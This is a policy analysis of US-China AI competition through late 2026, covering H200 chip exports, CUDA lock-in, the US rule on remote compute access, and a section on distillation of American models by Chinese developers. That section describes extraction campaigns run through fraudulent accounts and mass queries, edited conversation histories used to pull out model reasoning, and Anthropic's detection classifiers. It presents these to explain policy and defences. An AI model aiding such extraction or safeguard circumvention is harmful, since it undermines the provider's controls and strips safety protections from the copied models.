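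In April 2025, Washington began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese authorities then discouraged domestic firms from buying it. In December, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

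Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington had issued its remote access rule the day before Nvidia halted the sales. The company may have been responding to that rule, to the scrutiny that followed Huang's resignation, or to Beijing's refusal to admit the chips Nvidia already had waiting.

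*Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the Beijing technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong predicted Nvidia's new compliance committee could lead the company to restrict itself. That would be another way for Chinese customers to lose supplies. Shipments had stopped even though the US government had not announced that it was cancelling the licences.

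Nvidia could afford to lose its Chinese sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion it reported in data centre revenue. China's share had been about 12 per cent, counting only H20s, when Washington restricted that chip in April 2025. In Hirschman's terms, Nvidia now had much less to lose from a break with its Chinese customers, so they had less influence over it.

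### How many chips reached China

The figures that companies, officials and journalists have given for the H200 measure different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 2 million | Chips that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered |
| January | More than 400,000 | Chips that Beijing conditionally cleared for three companies |
| May | Up to 75,000 per company | The limit on each US licence |
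| July | Fewer than 200,000 | Chips that Beijing might approve in total |
| 14 July | "Very few" | Chips that had reached China or Hong Kong |
| Mid-August | About 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Mid-August | About 500,000 | Chips Nvidia held, most of them built for China |
| Late July to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China |
| Early November | About 600,000 | Chips stored in Hong Kong |

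"Very few" is the easiest claim to explain, because it was probably accurate when it was made. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said it to a congressional committee on 14 July, before the August deliveries.

Comparing the sales figure with the others requires a price per chip. Reuters reports that traders in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to roughly $35,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received between $25,000 and $35,000 for each chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 70,000 to 95,000 of them. Some of the money may have come from H20s, in which case the number of H200s would be smaller.

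That is several times the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. But by November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' sources. If all ten or so licensed companies had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, close to what the sales figure implies.

Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales to China that quarter. It is also unlikely to have sold them earlier, since Kessler had said in July that very few had reached even Hong Kong. Much of the stock may have been the 500,000 chips that Nvidia was holding in August. A smaller number could have belonged to Chinese companies that had paid for them and were waiting for permission to import them.

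The limit on each licence is also uncertain. The Next Web notes that the Financial Times put it at 100,000 chips, though earlier reports had said 75,000 and nobody had documented a change. With ten companies, the 600,000 chips would fit under either limit.

An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100. By leaving the stock in Hong Kong, Beijing was therefore giving up computing power equal to about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

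### How Nvidia's software keeps customers

Lutnick's plan relied on software as well as chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2006, and has since added large libraries of ready-made code for AI. Most developers use CUDA indirectly, by describing a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the work to Nvidia's libraries. These libraries contain kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic quickly on Nvidia's chips.

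Moving a simple model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can be fairly easy, because PyTorch can pass the work to Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's. Moving a frontier model is harder, because the developer has to redo and test much of the code it wrote for its own kernels, which handle unusual parts of the model, and much of its method for dividing a training run among thousands of chips so that they spend little time waiting for one another. Some faults show up only after days of training, when the model stops improving or a group of chips fails.

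Chinese engineers' familiarity with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, makes it harder to switch to Huawei chips. They learn CUDA at university, find answers to problems with it online, and use research code written for Nvidia chips. An employer that chooses Huawei has to train its staff, who may get less done while they learn.

A company can choose again between Nvidia and Chinese chips each time it replaces them, typically after four to six years. In an invented example, an Nvidia data centre costs 100 and an equally fast Chinese one costs 80. A new company would choose the Chinese one. An established company would also have to spend 40 on rewriting software and retraining staff, for a total of 120, so it would stay with Nvidia. If it did switch, it would break even after buying two Chinese data centres and save money from the third. A government planning for the next fifteen years may therefore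 want a company to switch when the company, worried about its next model, doesn't.

If Nvidia stopped supplying a Chinese company, the company could start moving to Huawei while its existing Nvidia chips were still running. AI models that write code may also make it easier to translate kernels from one system to another, which would make companies less dependent on CUDA.

Nvidia graphics cards weaker than the H200 would also keep Chinese developers on CUDA if Beijing let them in. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards comply with US export rules and run the same Nvidia software as the H200.

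### Arguments over selling

Huang argued that export controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). If Chinese companies use American chips, American firms earn the money, and Chinese developers improve Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's.

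He also told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That describes the blocked trade in advanced chips better than the whole market, where one analyst put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 per cent. The controls were not the only cause of the decline, since Beijing was also turning away chips that Washington had approved.

John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued against the H20 sales in a letter to Lutnick. He thought it was misleading to compare the H20 with better American chips, and that it should be compared with chips China could make in large numbers. By that standard, the H20 was very good, especially for inference. He wrote that H20s had enabled DeepSeek to develop its R1 reasoning model and that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on them.

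Moolenaar argued that Huawei couldn't supply the customers Nvidia turned away, whereas Huang's supporters might say that refusing to sell only sends those customers to Huawei. He cited the US government's estimate of about 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, which is too few to replace most of the lost H20s. The estimate left out the silicon from TSMC, but Huawei's backlog of orders suggests that Moolenaar is largely right for now, though his argument will weaken as Chinese factories expand.

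He also worried that Chinese companies could train models on American chips and give the models away, and that other countries might then adopt Chinese AI. Selling chips to keep Chinese developers on American technology could therefore cause American AI companies to lose customers elsewhere.

Moolenaar would have allowed some sales, up to a limit set slightly above the performance of current Chinese chips and adjusted over time. This is close to Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead. They differed mostly over how large the step should be and how to measure it. Moolenaar started from what China could produce, while Lutnick started from Nvidia's best chip. Lutnick's approach would let Nvidia sell China better chips whenever its best chip improved, even if Chinese factories had made no progress.

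The argument for selling works best if Chinese companies decide how many chips to buy. Many would probably have bought as many as they could, since the H200 was better than anything Huawei sold. But Beijing could limit imports to enough chips to train a few important models, and reserve inference, where demand was growing quickly, for Chinese processors. China would then get much of the immediate benefit with less of the dependence that Lutnick wanted in return.

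### Why Beijing resisted

Fear of spying explains only part of Beijing's response. Chinese officials were willing to let ByteDance and DeepSeek do training runs on H200s, even though these contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would not make them safe if engineers on the mainland sent their data there. Officials who believed in a backdoor might accept the risk for private companies and refuse it for the government and army, but that doesn't explain why they preferred Chinese chips for ordinary inference.

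Fear of being cut off better explains Beijing's position, because it gives Beijing a reason to limit the number of chips wherever they are. Within a few years, Washington had let companies buy the H20, stopped the sales and allowed them again. Then Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and gave no explanation. A company that had planned its next data centre around licensed H200s would have had to change its plans, while one that had received 10,000 for a few training runs could keep using them.

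The clearest evidence on Beijing's motives points to industrial policy. The Next Web reports that Beijing told companies to keep H200s outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, and the preference for Chinese chips in inference would also protect them. Huawei can't meet current demand, but shielding it from competition could still help because the new factories that China is paying for will need customers in a few years, and engineers who spend those years on CUDA will be harder to persuade to switch to Chinese chips. This is China's self-reliance policy applied to one product, and it would make sense even if Lutnick had said nothing.

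His remark probably did some harm. Chinese officials took it as an insult and soon increased the pressure on companies. It also gave them a convenient argument, since an American minister had publicly described the dependence they were warning about. But the insult can't explain the whole policy, though it may have affected the timing. Officials had been promoting Chinese chips before he spoke, and they were still limiting imports of a much better chip more than a year later.

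Beijing may also have been holding out for a better offer. When it discouraged H20 purchases in August 2025, Nvidia was already developing a stronger chip for China. The Financial Times reported that month that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Four months later, Trump offered the H200. But Huang had been lobbying for H200 sales for his own reasons, so Beijing's refusal of the H20 may not have led to the better offer.

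The delay raised costs for Chinese companies. By October, the price of H200 servers on the unofficial market had tripled, and a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still banned, cost more than 20 million yuan. Nvidia's sales figures suggest that it owns nearly all of the H200s in Hong Kong, in which case Beijing may no longer be able to get the chips it was keeping in reserve. If Chinese companies own some of them, Beijing can relieve the shortage a little by letting those in.

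## Rented computing power abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. A data centre operator in Malaysia or Singapore would buy the chips, and engineers in Beijing would use them over the internet. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for much of this renting.

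### How renting got round the chip ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls for the Commerce Department. The controls cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or change hands abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau decided in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The US left that decision in place when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so Chinese firms increasingly rented chips abroad.

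*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these legal rentals, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against it.

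The Commerce Department announced the rule the following week. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chinese firms had therefore kept some of their access partly because Commerce was more cautious than another department about provoking China.

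### Why renting gives the supplier more control

Chips already in China would keep working under an embargo, so American officials have to set their conditions before the sale. For example, the H200 licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely. That condition would be difficult to enforce inside China. By contrast, an operator that rents out chips knows how many each customer uses and for how long, and can cut off a customer that breaks the terms.

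The harm from a cut-off depends on what the customer uses the rented chips for. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company that lost its rented chips could download the latest copy and continue training on its own chips, if it had enough. A company that used the rented chips to answer users' requests would have to replace them immediately or offer a slower service.

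Before November, the operators held most of this control. The US government could refuse to license new chips for some of them, but under its own interpretation of the law it had no authority over whom they served. The new rule gave it that legal authority, which Farrell and Newman think a government needs to use a chokepoint.

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would count as Chinese. The rule does not ban renting,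 and the bureau will consider each application case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800:

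12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is a small data centre by current standards. Developers often train models with sixteen-bit calculations, which an H100 does half as fast, at about 990 trillion per second. If 760 H100s spent 100 days training a model at 40 per cent of this peak speed, they would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. This is more than twice what Hausenloy and colleagues would allow outside their proposed international laboratory, but Forethought's limit is almost 400 times this amount. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

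The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after they have received their chips. Those that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The United States can't directly cut off a Malaysian data centre's customer, but few operators would want to lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips to keep one customer.

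Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, do not need a licence. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to select TikTok videos, but not to train a frontier model.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption doesn't cover the rule on Chinese customers, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence but would still need permission to rent Alibaba more computing power than the threshold. The bureau also warns that it may restrict imports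 from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

### What happened to the rental business

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the loss of computing power could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Both men were describing possible effects, and companies have a reason to prepare investors for bad news. Still, neither said Chinese chips could quickly fill the gap.

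The rule affected Chinese firms' suppliers before the 90 days were up. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Even if Washington later grants generous licences, some of this capacity may already have gone to other customers.

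The longer-term loss could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The projection assumed that firms could keep renting, so the loss would be smaller than the full increase if Washington grants some licences. But Huawei would struggle to replace even half of that increase within a year.

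China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington on 17 November of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for talks. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), accused Washington of coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to control what happens in other countries.

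Beijing had kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the mainland. Its complaint suggests that it was more comfortable with Chinese companies renting American chips abroad than with having them in Chinese data centres. One likely reason is that renting abroad relieved the shortage without giving Nvidia the domestic market that Beijing wanted to reserve for Huawei.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

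Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They talked for an hour and were warm towards each other in public (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It was their third meeting of the year. The earlier ones had led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks and to extend their trade truce until 10 January 2027.

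The main result on AI was a limit on its military use. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He thought competition over the technology would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's account, and it doesn't explain how either country would check the other's compliance. The agreement was relatively easy to make because it didn't require China to slow its AI development or the United States to supply any chips.

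The leaders did not resolve the dispute over chips and export controls. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce would apparently wait until the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

China's Commerce Ministry had complained two days before the meeting that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the leaders. Even if Washington answered that limits on military AI and limits on chips were separate, a Chinese official deciding whether to rely on an American promise would notice that the restrictions came during a period of unusually good relations.

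### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two directions American policy could take. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the largest American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

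Each figure below is the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tight enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes. A Chinese company would have little reason to accept supervision by an American cloud company if it could get smuggled chips or rent from an operator that asked no questions. That is a lot to assume, since Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

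Tight enforcement makes a large difference by 2027, when Chinese factories will still be producing relatively few good chips. By 2030 its effect depends heavily on how well those factories do. If they do badly, the American total is 17 times China's under tight enforcement, compared with five times under the rental policy. If they do well, the gap between the policies narrows to five times under enforcement and three times under rental.

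American policy may also affect Chinese chip production, since companies that can rent Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. If rental slowed Chinese production and tight enforcement sped it up, the American advantage in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. But under rental, China would own less of its computing power, and some of it would still depend on American permission. This outcome is far from certain, because shortages of memory and lithography machines could hold back Chinese production even if every customer in the country bought from Huawei.

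Which year matters more depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, think the first country to fully automate this process may gain a decisive lead, and that the United States can safely slow down only if it also slows China. They would care most about the gap in the next year or two. Huang and others expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American computing power. On their view, the gap in 2030 matters more, and so does who controls the supply.

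Rhodium thinks Washington will probably do some of each. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in influence at the White House could keep it from committing to either policy. Chinese companies' access would then be interrupted repeatedly but never cut off completely, giving them good reason to build substitutes and some American chips to use in the meantime.

### Could supervised rental still reassure China?

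A licensed rental scheme would benefit both governments. Alibaba could train models on better chips than it can buy, and keep the weights. American officials would know who was using the chips and could cut off a customer that broke the terms. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally use data centres inside the United States, so a version of this arrangement is already possible, though it gives Washington even more control than renting in Malaysia did.

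The November rule has made such an offer harder to believe. Chinese firms had relied on a legal interpretation that lasted nearly 18 years, and Washington changed it three days after publishing the new text. Using a data centre in a neutral country didn't protect them, because the rule applies to American chips wherever they are. Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November doesn't make the offer much more credible. Tan Kong Yam, an economist quoted by Kok and colleagues, concludes that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

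Longer notice would be the most useful improvement. Some Chinese buyers wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. With 90 days' notice, a company facing that wait would be short of computing power for at least nine months, even if it ordered replacements immediately. With 18 months' notice, it could probably finish its current training run and install other chips before the contract ended. Promising longer notice would also reduce the fear of a sudden loss, which can make conflict more attractive, as it did for Japan in 1941. But Washington could no longer act quickly if it found a Chinese company training a dangerous model, so it would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and Beijing would then worry about what counted as one.

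Congress could make the promise more durable by putting it into law, but it is currently considering tighter controls. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

The supervision that reassures Washington might also expose Chinese companies' research to their American competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also develop or invest in AI models. An independent inspector could confirm a customer's identity and the size of its training run without passing on the details, but China would have to trust the inspector, and the operator would still physically control the machines.

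Rented computing power therefore seems more useful to China as a supplement to its own chips than as a replacement for them. Chinese companies could rent to get through the current shortage, while keeping copies of everything they train and avoiding building services that would fail without rented computing power. The first licence decisions, which existing operators need by February, will show whether the US government will allow even this limited use.

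## Access to frontier models and the problem of distillation

A leader that rents chips to its rivals helps them train models. Hosted access to a finished model can also help them. The customer receives only the model's answers, but it can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. The companies have closed their services to China and tightened access for everyone else. In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, even for allies.

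### What a student model learns

To distil a model, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to give similar answers. The teacher may have learned to solve a problem through a long and expensive series of attempts, but the student can train on the worked solution. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

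DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model gives an idea of the savings from distillation. Its researchers trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved about 73 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest, close to R1's 80 per cent. The same model trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved only 47 per cent. The researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

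Distillation works best for skills that show up in the teacher model's answers, such as mathematics and coding, where the developer can also discard wrong solutions before training. It works badly for anything the questions don't cover. Training a student model on the teacher's answers to a million coding problems does little for its chemistry, even if the teacher is good at chemistry. The student's developer also doesn't learn how the teacher was trained, so it gets a better model but not the method for building the next one.

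Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

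### The accusations and the replies

Complaints about distillation go back to at least 2024, though the main accusations of 2026 were more specific. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. It adds that Google's threat analysts found similar attempts against Gemini and thought they had increased over the preceding year.

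| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | The largest campaign Anthropic knew of against its models |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Millions of exchanges since late 2024 |
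| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot AI | "Wide-scale" distillation |

Anthropic said the February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that the developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes Anthropic's later letter about Alibaba. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the September accusation against Moonshot.

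DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies Anthropic accused in February, allegedly made 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total. If well chosen, that many examples could still noticeably improve a particular skill, since 800,000 were enough to train the student model in DeepSeek's own experiment.

In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest claim, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

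China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times*' request for comment.

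The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. But Anthropic complains that the developers broke its terms of service and used accounts they were not entitled to, which is different from distilling a model with its owner's permission. CyberScoop points out that the American companies' position is also a little awkward, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

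### How much distillation explains China's progress

Nobody has measured well how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the companies' and agencies' disclosures describe particular campaigns but don't quantify their effect on Chinese AI as a whole. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His claim is weaker than the agencies' and seems easier to defend.

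Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to defend export controls. The controls would look pointless if Chinese developers had caught up by ingenuity alone, but might still be working if those developers had caught up by distilling, especially since large-scale distillation also takes chips. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic already supported the controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

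Z.AI appears to have relied on both distillation and its own engineering. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards would not have mattered if Z.AI had relied only on its own methods. But that month it also released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.AI, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion because of a new design.

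In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is much richer than Z.AI or Moonshot, so its choice doesn't show how they would have done without distillation.

Distillation can make a developer dependent on a supplier that never agreed to supply it, which is awkward for a country trying to catch up while pursuing self-reliance. If access ends, the developer's model keeps the abilities it has gained, but the developer cannot distill later models. Kratsios made a similar argument in his April memo, doubting that the abilities of distilled models would hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

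### Bans and countermeasures

The simplest defence is to keep Chinese customers out, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already doing in January 2025. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). Its ban also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

These bans also deny the service to honest users. A hospital in Shanghai that wanted Claude to summarise medical research would be refused for the same reason as a laboratory building a competitor. The bans alone did not stop distillation, since Anthropic made all its accusations after it had closed its service to China.

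Anthropic therefore built automated classifiers that look for patterns typical of distillation. It also shares warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, checks some types of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a further change in October 2026 that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

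Such limits also annoy people who are not distilling anything. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions that experts thought were aimed at Chinese laboratories, then withdrew part of its enforcement plan after AI researchers around the world objected.

The US government has responded mostly with warnings and threats. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios issued his memo the next day. TechRadar reports that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

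Zhou writes that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, argues that the response should include ways to hold the developers accountable and address their access to advanced chips. The November remote access rule restricted that access, but it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. Z.AI now faces both problems, and the Business Times' source thought the loss of computing power could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

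### Why a useful offer also teaches

Washington could reverse the bans and offer China hosted access to a frontier model in return for restraint. The offer would be worth most if Chinese users could send the model as many difficult questions as they liked, but a developer needs that same access to distill the model.

If 100,000 doctors in a health service each sent a model ten requests a day, their million daily requests would pass the total Anthropic alleged against MiniMax within two weeks. The supplier could not tell from the volume alone whether doctors or a training team had sent them. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests concentrated on a few valuable skills, but a hospital summarising patient records would also send very similar requests all day. To tell the difference, the supplier might have to read some of the requests, including patients' details.

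The supplier could also learn much about a rival's AI developers. Anthropic reports that it traced accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and that it watched MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that would use the results. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. A Chinese company using Claude with permission would be just as visible. For Fable 5, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. This is done for a good safety reason, but a Chinese official would find it hard to distinguish from surveillance, and could not check what else the company or its government did with the data.

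Offering an older model would reduce the supplier's risk, since a student model trained on its outputs could not learn the newest skills. But China is not far enough behind for this to work. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put the gap at about six months in January 2026, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A model too old to help Chinese developers improve their own would be no better than what they already had. Restricting the offer to a finished application, such as a tool for reading X-rays, would limit the risk better, because its answers would help train another X-ray tool but not a coding model. However, the benefit would be too small to persuade China to accept much restraint.

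Some leakage might even help a deal, since in Stafford and Trager's model sharing knowledge can sustain a bargain where cash payments fail. Hosted access with perfect protection against distillation would resemble those payments. If the leader openly allowed the recipient to distil an agreed model, the recipient would keep something if access were cut off and would have less reason to fear that happening.

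Both governments would have to accept serious drawbacks. Washington could not control what the student model did or ensure it kept the teacher model's safeguards, and American companies would help train cheaper competitors. China would get a copy of abilities the leader had already surpassed. Still, the terms would be open, whereas Chinese developers now get some of the same knowledge without China offering Washington any restraint in return.

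### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

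Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

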